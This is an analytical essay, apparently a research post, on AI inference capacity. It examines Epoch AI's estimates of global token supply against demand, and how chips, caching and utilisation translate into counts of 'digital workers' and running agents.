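The fixed delay and the slow memory reads take up most of the time with small batches, but they matter much less with 10,000 requests, where the result depends mainly on the 65% arithmetic efficiency. Epoch AI's estimate for the world therefore comes from the batch sizes where the corrections are smallest. Epoch AI also has the least evidence for these batch sizes, because the largest Kimi runs in InferenceX used far fewer chips than a full rack.

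The table also shows that raising the minimum speed for each user from 40 to 105 tokens per second would cut the same rack's total output to about a quarter. Speculative decoding would reduce this trade-off but not eliminate it.

DeepSeek's production figures suggest that 65% efficiency is optimistic. At 74 billion operations per uncached token, its prefill machines reached about 15% of their peak 8-bit speed in production and about 30% in the recorded run. Nvidia's newer racks have much better links and later software, so their efficiency may well be higher. But the estimate of 20 billion tokens per second would fall to about 9 billion at 30% efficiency, and to fewer than 5 billion at 15%.

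### Why long prompts cut the answer 40-fold

The corrected model gives a total for all 48,000 racks of 20 billion output tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, 6 billion for 25,000 and 500 million for 128,000. The table breaks down the milliseconds of a GB200 rack's time that one request needs at full hardware speed, assuming that each prompt token attends only to the text before it.

| Input tokens | Prefill: parameters | Prefill: attention | Decoding arithmetic | Total arithmetic | Cache reads |
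|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 25,000 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 128,000 | 11.4 | 45.5 | 2.9 | 59.8 | 7.8 |

A prompt 16 times as long needs 16 times as much arithmetic for the parameters. Attention needs 256 times as much, because there are 16 times as many tokens and each attends to 16 times as many others. Its share of prefill rises from a fifth at 8,000 tokens to four fifths at 128,000. Total arithmetic rises about 50-fold, close to the 40-fold drop in Epoch AI's results. At 65% efficiency, the arithmetic in the last row would limit all the racks together to about 640 million tokens per second, not far above the published 500 million.

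Epoch AI's formulas imply that the longer of these requests are less limited by memory than the shorter ones, although Epoch writes the opposite. At 128,000 tokens, the arithmetic takes almost eight times as long as the cache reads. Epoch's statement would be right for requests whose input is already cached, because those need little prefill.

Most input to a coding agent is of that kind, because the agent sends its whole conversation again at every turn and only the latest part is new to the server. If 80% of a 128,000-token prompt were cached, the arithmetic for each request would take 22 milliseconds instead of 60, and the world's chips could produce about 1.4 billion tokens per second instead of 500 million. If the whole prompt were cached, memory would become the limit. According to Epoch AI's corrected figures, the chips could then produce about 1.3 billion tokens per second without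 speculative decoding and up to 5 billion with it.

InferenceX, the benchmark behind the calibration, had a similar gap. Lau, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerfBench*, criticize it for filling requests with random tokens at fixed lengths, which doesn't reproduce the growing conversations of agents. In their tests of Llama 3.1 70B on H100s at full load, switching from chat to coding agents raised the time to the first token from 239 to 1,139 milliseconds and the time for each later token from 19 to 28 milliseconds. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the benchmark now also includes recorded agent sessions, with pauses between turns, agents that start other agents, and repeated use of the same cache. A calibration based on those runs would reflect agent workloads better than one based on single requests.

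### Which chips are really available

Several other assumptions could raise or lower the estimate. It covers only 40% of the world's AI computing power, so older Nvidia chips and chips from Google, Amazon and others would add to it. It also counts every Blackwell chip sold, whether or not it was running. If only 60–80% were running at the end of 2025, as in Epoch AI's later estimate for all AI chips, the 20 billion tokens per second would fall to 12–16 billion. Developers also need many of their chips, about half in OpenAI's case, for research and training.

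Kimi K2.6 is smaller than the best closed models and was about as capable as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Moonshot charged $4 per million output tokens for it, while OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is gross margin and that Moonshot sells nearly at cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost almost four times as much to serve as Kimi K2.6, and the same chips could produce only about a quarter as many GPT-5.5 tokens.

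### Supply and demand

Epoch AI projects supply from the growth of the world's AI arithmetic capacity (3.4-fold per year) and memory bandwidth (4.1-fold per year). The slower of the two limits supply growth in the long run, so Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold per year for a fixed model and context length. It found little difference between short and long prompts.

Epoch AI compares this with demand, which it estimates is growing roughly 10-fold per year. No one publishes the demand for tokens from a fixed model at a fixed price, so it relies on three substitutes: Google's token counts, an estimate of all tokens processed worldwide, and AI use by engineers at large technology companies.

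#### Google's token counts

Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that Google's products processed over 3.2 quadrillion tokens per month, or 1.2 billion per second. That total almost certainly includes input tokens. If Google processed eight input tokens for each output token, it would be generating about 130 million output tokens per second, less than 1% of Epoch AI's estimate of supply for short prompts.

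The monthly count grew less than 10-fold. It rose 6.7-fold from 480 trillion a year earlier, after rising almost 50-fold the year before. Traffic from developers who use Google's models directly has grown even more slowly. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) gives 7 billion tokens per minute, and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) gives nearly 32 billion a year later. That is 4.6-fold growth, and the 40% rise over the last three months corresponds to 3.8-fold per year, barely faster than supply.

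These totals also mix models of very different sizes. Google generates summaries for billions of searches, and nothing suggests that it uses a trillion-parameter model for most of them. When it moves traffic to a smaller model, the token count can rise while the load on its chips falls. Google's in-house programming tools are the part of the total most likely to need large models and long contexts. Their usage grew from half a trillion tokens per day in March 2026 to more than three trillion in May, which is still only about 3% of the company's total.

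#### Tokens worldwide

For the whole world, Epoch AI uses an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View of 40 quadrillion tokens per quarter, or about 5 billion per second. That figure also includes input tokens, so it must be converted for comparison with the supply of output tokens.

| Input tokens per request | Supply of output tokens | Supply of all tokens | World traffic as output tokens | Supply divided by traffic |
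|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion/s | 180 billion/s | 560 million/s | 36 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion/s | 156 billion/s | 200 million/s | 31 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion/s | 65 billion/s | 39 million/s | 13 |

Epoch AI says the chips could handle the world's traffic at least with short and medium prompts. If supply and demand are measured in the same tokens, the chips could handle it with long prompts too. Counting input tokens also reduces the 40-fold drop in supply to less than threefold, because the longest requests contain 14 times as many total tokens as the shortest.

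A surplus this large is hard to reconcile with a shortage unless real services get far less out of their chips than the estimate assumes, which they probably do. DeepSeek's daily output was a fifth of its network limit, about half of all chips may be doing other work, and the best closed models cost several times as much to run as Kimi K2.6. Together, these factors could use up most or all of the surplus.

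Estimates of world traffic also differ. I/O Fund's *ai token demand shattering forecasts* puts it at about 11 quadrillion tokens per month, close to Exponential View's figure. But it also cites Goldman Sachs's May 2026 estimate of 5.6 quadrillion, up from 1.7 quadrillion in mid-2025. By Goldman's numbers, demand grew 3.3-fold in roughly a year, almost exactly as fast as supply. Goldman forecasts nearly 120 quadrillion by mid-2030, which implies average growth of about 2.3-fold per year from 2025.

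Cached input makes all of these counts harder to interpret. A coding agent whose context grows steadily to 32,000 tokens over 88 turns, about the length of the sessions that Lau and colleagues tested, submits 1.4 million input tokens, of which only 32,000 are new. If the provider counts every submitted token, a shift from chat to agents can multiply the token count without a similar rise in computation. Lau and colleagues found that coding agents read about 355 tokens for each token they write, far more than the 8 or 25 that Epoch AI uses to convert its figures.

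#### Engineers who use AI heavily

The last proxy is how many tokens would be used if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as much as engineers at Meta or Apple. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. At 25 input tokens per output token, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 per day, which buys about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, along with the accompanying input.

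There are about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI every day. That implies about 14 million daily users, who would need between 160 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. Epoch AI rounds the lower figure to 200 million and says the chips would struggle to meet demand in this range at the longest prompts, for which they can supply only 500 million tokens per second.

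The demand figure is based on 25 input tokens per output token, and the supply figure on 128. With 128 for both, $300 would buy only about 6.7 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6 at the prices implied by Epoch AI's calculation, which lowers the maximum demand from 4 billion to 1.1 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI also assumes that 80% of the input is cached when it calculates prices, but that none is when it estimates supply. With the same caching for both, supply would be 1.4 billion tokens per second, slightly more than the maximum demand of 1.1 billion.

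The $300 is also an upper limit on what some engineers may spend, not an average. If scarcity doubled the price of Kimi K2.6, those engineers would get half as many tokens for their $300, and the shortage would raise prices before it caused providers to refuse requests. Meta's average has a different weakness, because it includes many employees who don't write software.

#### How soon demand could overtake supply

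If demand grows 10-fold per year and supply 3.4-fold, the ratio of supply to demand falls by a factor of 2.9 each year. A 31-fold surplus would then last a little over three years, or five years if demand grew at the 6.7-fold rate of Google's total. If only a tenth of that surplus is usable, it would last about one year at the faster rate of demand growth and a year and a half at the slower one. The date of a shortage therefore depends at least as much on how efficiently companies use their chips today as on the growth rates. Epoch AI describes its demand figures as highly uncertain.

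The supply trend is also uncertain. JPMorgan estimated in June 2026 that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, or about 1.5-fold per year. If the number of chips in use grows at a similar rate, the average chip would have to become more than twice as fast each year for total capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year. A GB300 rack has 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack and the same memory bandwidth.

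### Would cheaper models relieve a shortage?

Both growth rates are for tokens, but users care about what the tokens accomplish. A model that can do last year's work with a tenth of the computation increases capacity for that work as much as having ten times as many chips. Epoch AI makes this argument too, and expects a shortage to push everyday users toward smaller models while companies reserve the largest ones for work such as programming, where the best results justify a high price. Since small models improve quickly, everyday users might not lose any abilities they have now.

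*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold per year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell even faster, from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. If costs keep falling at the average rate, work that takes all of today's serving capacity would cost about 8% as much a year from now.

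Only part of that decline frees up chips, because some of it comes from cheaper hardware, which the supply forecast already counts, and some may come from providers accepting lower profits. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech tried to remove both effects. They looked only at open models, for which competition should keep prices near cost, and took the lowest price any provider charged on current hardware. They estimate that efficiency improves 3- to 10-fold per year. The low end comes from a regression on all open models, and the high end from the cheapest model at each level of ability.

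How fast costs fall also varies widely between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold per year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for output tokens fell about half as fast as those for input tokens, so decoding may benefit less than prefill.

Even the low estimate would change Epoch AI's comparison. If supply for a fixed model grows 3.4-fold per year and efficiency grows threefold, the world's chips can do about 10 times as much work at a fixed level of ability each year as the year before, which matches the fastest estimate of token growth. Some of this work could also move out of data centers, since Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are at most about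 a year behind the frontier.

The most valuable uses move to each new model as it appears, which weakens this argument. An engineer who can hand a harder task to the latest model gains little from doing last year's tasks more cheaply. Lower prices also make new uses worthwhile, and those require chips too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 and that its spending grows fourfold per year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. So far, these companies have responded to greater efficiency by buying more computing power. Cheaper models are therefore likely to protect access to existing abilities, but they may do little to prevent a shortage of computing power for the newest models.

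### What has happened since May 2026

Epoch AI's clearest example of rationing is that Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at other times. This happened before Epoch made its estimate, and the later evidence is mostly about prices.

Computing power became more expensive through the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% from October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*). Some server manufacturers raised prices months after customers had signed contracts, because of a memory shortage (Ferreira, 2026, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*), and financial firms still paid. Expensive memory is a separate problem from strong demand for tokens, although it also slows the growth of supply. Buyers who accept such increases presumably expect to use the servers.

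Anthropic rented more capacity from SpaceX. The rent was $1.25 billion per month under the terms SpaceX disclosed in June and will be about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered all of the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

In November, some prices began to fall. *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a SemiAnalysis report on the rental market. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid. An index of actual rental deals showed the B300 down 24% since mid-October and the B200 down about 9% since early November. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, older chips with the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory. SpaceX is offering them for about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the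 market rate.

These signs suggest a looser market, but not yet a surplus. At $5 per hour, the H200s would rent for about $180 million per month, or 6% of what Anthropic will pay SpaceX under the larger agreement. The company may be replacing old chips with new ones. Even after the recent decline, B200 rents were 48% higher than in late August. New US rules may also have increased the supply of chips for American customers by preventing Chinese companies from using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

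According to Parekh, Anthropic's token prices fell 49% over the same months that B200 rental prices rose 48%. Epoch AI had expected scarcity to raise the price of tokens from large models. Chips did become scarcer, but better efficiency, a shift to cheaper models or lower margins more than offset the higher chip prices. If efficiency was the main reason, a forecast based on a fixed model like Kimi K2.6 can correctly predict chip scarcity and still be wrong about what users pay.

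## From one developer's chips to a number of digital workers

A count of tokens doesn't measure how much work the tokens do. In October 2025, Epoch AI tried to convert tokens into work for OpenAI. It estimated that the company had enough chips to run about 7 million "digital workers" on the tasks AI could then perform, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI estimated how large the AI workforce already was to inform a debate about economic growth. Companies can double their stock of AI chips in a year, much faster than the human population can grow. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of chips, and the economy might grow many times faster than it does today.

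### From chips to tokens

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's output in two ways. The first starts from the hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to serve its models. At full speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations per day. Epoch AI assumed a utilisation between 5% and 30%, which leaves roughly 10²⁵. It guessed that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing the daily operations by the operations per token gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens per day. If utilisation also varies over its full range, the estimate widens to between 7 and 250 trillion.

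The second estimate starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages per day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion per day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for developers who use the models directly, that makes 20 trillion tokens per day. Epoch AI combined the two estimates and got a median of 19 trillion tokens per day, or 220 million per second.

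This total probably includes a lot of input. A prompt token takes about as many operations as an output token, so dividing a day's operations by the operations per token counts both kinds. On the day DeepSeek described, output made up only 39% of the tokens its chips processed, even excluding cached input. At the same share, OpenAI's models would have generated about 7 trillion output tokens per day.

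Prices and revenue also imply that many of the 19 trillion tokens per day were input, or output that users got for free or at a discount. At the $10 per million output tokens that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5, that many tokens would bring in $69 billion per year. A year later, OpenAI's annualized revenue was $40 billion, according to a chart in Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

### From tokens to workers

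To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first used the speed of human thought, 380 words per minute, which Steinhardt had also used. Over an eight-hour day, that comes to about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, assuming a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thought.

The other conversion relies on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models software tasks and compares the results with how long people take on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour workday is then equivalent to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output corresponds to 2.4 to 24 million digital workers.

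Epoch AI mixed the two conversions because the right ratio depends on the task. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a human translator would think while doing the same job, but it may need many more than a human programmer to debug a program. The mixture has a median of 7 million digital workers.

Earlier estimates often divided computing power by the power of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations per day amount to only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI calls this 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its figures give a factor of about 70. Even a factor of 70 is too high, because the brain calculation assumes workers think around the clock. If they work eight-hour days, the same operations would supply about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

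### Where the uncertainty comes from

The interval from 400,000 to 300 million spans a factor of 750. The ranges Epoch AI gives for each step show roughly where this spread comes from.

| Step | Range | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 0.8–1.4 million H100-equivalents | 1.75 |
| Utilisation | 5–30% | 6 |
| Operations per token | 100–600 billion | 6 |
| Tokens per human workday | 240,000–8 million | 33 |

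If the steps are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the squared widths of the ranges on a logarithmic scale add up. The conversion to human work accounts for about two thirds of the total variance, and utilisation and operations per token account for a sixth each. The number of chips accounts for almost none, so better information about OpenAI's data centers would hardly narrow the estimate.

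Combined this way, the four ranges span a factor of only about 80, so the full calculation must allow for more uncertainty than they do. But ordinary assumptions are enough to reach the extremes. At human thinking speed, 300 million workers correspond to 72 trillion tokens per day, about four times the median. At 8 million tokens per workday, 400,000 workers correspond to 3.2 trillion, a sixth of the median.

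### What a single utilisation figure hides

Utilisation may be the second-largest source of uncertainty, but it is the one we can learn about from hardware limits. Epoch AI used it to account for memory, communication, idle time and everything else that keeps chips below their peak performance.

Epoch AI's range of 5% to 30% is reasonable for average utilisation. DeepSeek's production figures imply about 7% for decoding and 10% for the whole service. They only weakly confirm the range, though, because Epoch AI based it partly on an estimate for DeepSeek's R1.

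Utilisation, however, depends on how the operator uses the chips. The eight H100s in the earlier example could reach 30% of their peak with 800 requests but only 0.2% with one. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a measured example from MLCommons, an industry group that runs benchmarks. Nvidia's Vera Rubin hardware produced 48,929 tokens per second when serving 1,536 requests at 31.9 tokens per second each. When serving five requests at 160.9 tokens per second each, it produced 804, about a sixtieth as many. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had glossed over how fast the AI systems run.

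High utilisation can also be a sign of waste. WEKA, a data-storage company, and Nebius tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on eight B300 chips with 512 coding sessions at once. When the caches could only stay in HBM, 60% of the prefill work was reprocessing text from earlier in the session, which kept the arithmetic units busy. After the companies added shared flash storage for the caches, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour. WEKA has an interest in this result because it sells such storage, but the mechanism is plausible, since HBM holds few long contexts.

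Modeling a developer's total memory bandwidth is a better method, which Epoch AI suggested in a footnote and Dean used for *AI 2027*. If each of OpenAI's 480,000 H100-equivalents has the bandwidth of one H100, together they can read 1.6 million terabytes per second. Dividing this by 220 million tokens per second gives 7.3 gigabytes of memory reads per token. If batches are so large that reading the weights adds little per token, this is enough for a context of about 45,000 tokens with a cache like Llama 3 70B's, or 209,000 with one as compact as Kimi K2.6's.

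If chips use 30% of their bandwidth, as Epoch AI later found for Kimi's benchmark runs, these contexts shrink to about 13,000 and 63,000 tokens. The estimate of 19 trillion tokens per day is therefore within the memory limit for chats, which are usually short. Whether it is also within the limit for agents with long contexts would depend heavily on the model's design.

### Counting chips by what they can serve

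H100-equivalents count arithmetic, so they have the same weakness as the utilisation figure. On November 9, 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The index holds the workload fixed and expresses each chip's capacity in GB300-equivalents. Epoch AI introduced it because inference can improve much more from chip to chip than arithmetic speed suggests (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

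The table shows how many H100s one GB300 equals on four measures. The last figure, which applies to agents, comes from Nexithon Technologies' summary of the index.

| Measure | H100s per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 2.5 |
| 4-bit arithmetic (8-bit for the H100) | 7.5 |
| Inference Performance Index | about 25 |

A developer with 1 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit arithmetic, could have 1 million H100s or 400,000 GB300s. According to the index, those GB300s could run as many agents as 10 million H100s. The October 2025 estimate accounts for part of this difference because it counts 4-bit operations on chips that support them, but the third and fourth rows still differ by a factor of 3.3.

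Dean's bandwidth unit doesn't explain the difference either, since it counts a GB300 as only 2.4 H100s. The missing factor is partly memory capacity. An operator serving Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token contexts would need 4.5 gigabytes of cache per request. Eight H100s hold 640 gigabytes, and the weights take up 500, which leaves room for 31 requests, or about 4 per chip. A GB200 rack stores the weights once for 72 chips and has room for almost 3,000 requests, or 41 per chip.

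Both systems read their full memory in 24 milliseconds, which gives each user about 42 tokens per second. Each H100 can then produce at most about 160 tokens per second and each GB200 about 1,700. The GB200 therefore has about ten times the throughput of the H100 with 2.4 times the bandwidth. This calculation covers only decoding and ignores communication.

The links between chips matter for the same reason. The index gives a GB300 in a rack of 72 about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a machine of eight, although both use the same silicon. Larger groups of linked chips can store fewer copies of the weights and put fewer experts on each chip.

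However, a ratio between two chips is only valid for a particular workload. NVIDIA reports that, per megawatt, a GB300 rack produces up to 15 times as many tokens as H200 machines when serving DeepSeek V4 Pro, and up to 80 times as many when serving Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, more than twice the memory of eight H100s. These are a manufacturer's best cases, but they fit the pattern that older machines fall furthest behind on the largest models. As models grow, an H100 will count as a smaller fraction of a GB300.

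The index also affects growth estimates. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines it with chip sales data to estimate the 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity mentioned earlier. A forecaster who kept utilisation constant and updated only the chips' arithmetic capacity would have underestimated that year's growth by a factor of 1.8.

### American and Chinese chips

China is far behind the United States in arithmetic capacity. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, compare the two countries' main suppliers. Huawei's Ascend 950 has about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's B300 and half that of an H100. Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million,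 so its output will provide roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

The gap between the countries' stocks could be wider if measured by inference capacity instead. The American lead would grow from 7:1 to about 43:1 under three assumptions: all the GB200 and GB300 racks, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, were in the United States; each unit of their arithmetic was worth ten times as much as an H100's; and all other chips performed like H100s. The true ratio is surely lower, because some racks are in other countries and some other chips are less limited than H100s.

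Huawei's chips may also do better at inference than their arithmetic speed suggests. The company plans to connect 8,192 of them in one system, with more bandwidth between nearby chips than between distant ones. In December 2026, the Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its M4 model produced 1,589 tokens per second on each Huawei Ascend 950DT chip. Downing (2026) reports in *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* that this matches rival models on the GB300. If the chips were equal, Huawei's 2026 output would amount to a quarter of Nvidia's instead of a twenty-fifth.

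But MiniMax compared different models, and a smaller or more efficient model produces more tokens on any chip. MiniMax also moves KV caches to solid-state drives to get around the limits of HBM, and the test by WEKA and Nebius shows that Nvidia's chips benefit from flash storage too. The earlier R1 tests are a fairer comparison because they used the same model, and in them Huawei's older Ascend 910 chips roughly matched DeepSeek's H800s. So Huawei can compete with an older Nvidia chip at inference, but the R1 tests are little evidence of how it compares with the GB300.

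### The stocks of five developers

The number of chips is the most certain input to the digital-worker estimate, and Epoch AI has since updated it. The table below gives the computing power that five developers used in December 2025, including rented chips. The last column converts this into digital workers at the October 2025 ratio of 7 million workers per 480,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion assumes that each developer uses half its chips for inference, as OpenAI did, and runs a model like GPT-5.

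| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

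OpenAI's new figure of 1.74 million is consistent with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 1.1 million for late September 2025. If its stock grew exponentially at a steady rate from 386,000 at the end of 2024 to the new figure, it would have been about 1.2 million in late September. OpenAI is also the only one of the five to have published its capacity over time, which it reported as electrical power. This rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Its arithmetic capacity grew 17-fold over the same period, so arithmetic capacity per watt rose by about a third each year.

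The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wider because their parent companies also use chips for cloud customers and other AI products. Even the widest interval spans less than a factor of three, far less than the uncertainty about how many tokens replace a day of human work.

### Agents that work around the clock

In a newer estimate, Epoch AI starts from memory instead of arithmetic. HBM limits the production of AI chips, so Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate how many GB300-equivalents manufacturers could build with the HBM projected to ship from 2025 through 2027. Stewart gives the result as 30 to 170 million agents running at the same time on the most capable models, which would supply as many working hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees.

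The choice of model matters more here than the hardware. The chips could run 30 to 60 million agents with Claude Fable 5 but 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 30 times as many.

Working hours explain the step from agents to employees. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. Counting hours avoids having to estimate how many tokens a workday is worth, but it assumes that an hour of an agent's work equals an hour of a person's, whatever the agent's speed. Nothing in the hardware calculation supports that assumption.

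### What 10,000 agents need

A smaller case illustrates these conversions. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Suppose each agent wrote continuously at 50 tokens per second, which is close to the standard speed of commercial services. Together they would have generated 500,000 tokens per second, for a total of 158 billion over the whole run.

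The next table shows how many Blackwell racks that takes for a model the size of Kimi K2.6. The first three rows use Epoch AI's calibrated throughput for an average rack.

| Input tokens per 1,000 output tokens | Share of input cached | Racks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | None | 1.2 |
| 25,000 | None | 4 |
| 128,000 | None | 48 |
| 128,000 | 95% | 7–21 |

In the first three rows, the average rack only has to generate 35 tokens per second for each user. At 50 tokens per second and without speculative decoding, the number of racks in the first row would rise to about 1.4.

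The last row is the most realistic for agents with long contexts. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that more than 95% of the KV cache is reused in the coding sessions of AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark built to represent agents. With so little prefill left, reading the caches becomes the main limit, and the agents would need about 21 GB200 racks without speculative decoding, or about 7 if speculative decoding tripled the decoding speed. Both figures assume that the operator can store the caches while agents wait for their tools.

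Even 48 racks contain only about 3,500 chips, or roughly 8,600 H100-equivalents by 8-bit arithmetic. That is half a percent of OpenAI's stock of computing chips in December 2025. A larger model than Kimi K2.6 would need more, but a company of OpenAI's size could still run 10,000 agents with little effect on its other services.

It is much less clear how many workers these 10,000 agents represent. Each agent writes 4.3 million tokens per day. For the same hardware, speed and number of tokens, the agents together equal 178,000 workers by human thinking speed, 42,000 by hours worked, and between 5,400 and 54,000 by the METR conversion.

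Counting input tokens would inflate these numbers further, because agents mostly reread old text. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and humans for 1.4 trillion. Dividing the agents' total by 240,000 tokens per workday would count each rereading as new work.

### Tasks that AI can do only in part

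Seven million digital workers couldn't have done the jobs of 7 million people in 2025, because most jobs include tasks that AI could not do, however many tokens it used. If AI could do 30% of the work in a typical job, 7 million digital workers could take over that share of 23 million jobs, and 16 million people would still have to do the rest. With fewer people, some of the digital workers would have nothing to do. The headline number doesn't account for this, so it can make AI seem able to replace more workers than it can.

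Epoch AI accepts the objection and limits its claim to tasks that AI can already perform. It argues that the share of such tasks is growing, which makes the estimate more meaningful over time. It expects the number to become at least a lower bound on AI's economic impact, since future systems will also do things no human can. Partial automation can matter too, because it is cheap. An hour of debugging that costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it would cost $1 to $10 with GPT-5.

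The remaining tasks have been hard to automate. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. These tasks came from a single research group, and the same generation of models has solved famous mathematical problems. A single exchange rate between agents and employees works badly because the models' performance varies so much between tasks. Ten thousand agents may be worth more than any number of people on one task and less than a single employee on another.

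The lower-bound argument also assumes that someone will want all this work. Stewart calls demand for so many agents an open question. If companies can't find enough suitable tasks, many of the possible workers will never run, and the chips will serve fewer users at higher speeds or do something else.

Seven million digital workers would have been less than 1% of the world's working population, so Epoch AI concluded that even perfect substitutes for human workers could not have caused explosive growth at that scale. The effect on AI research could be larger, because the leading developers together employed only about 10,000 people. Millions of digital researchers would multiply that workforce by several hundred, although a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could still hold back progress.
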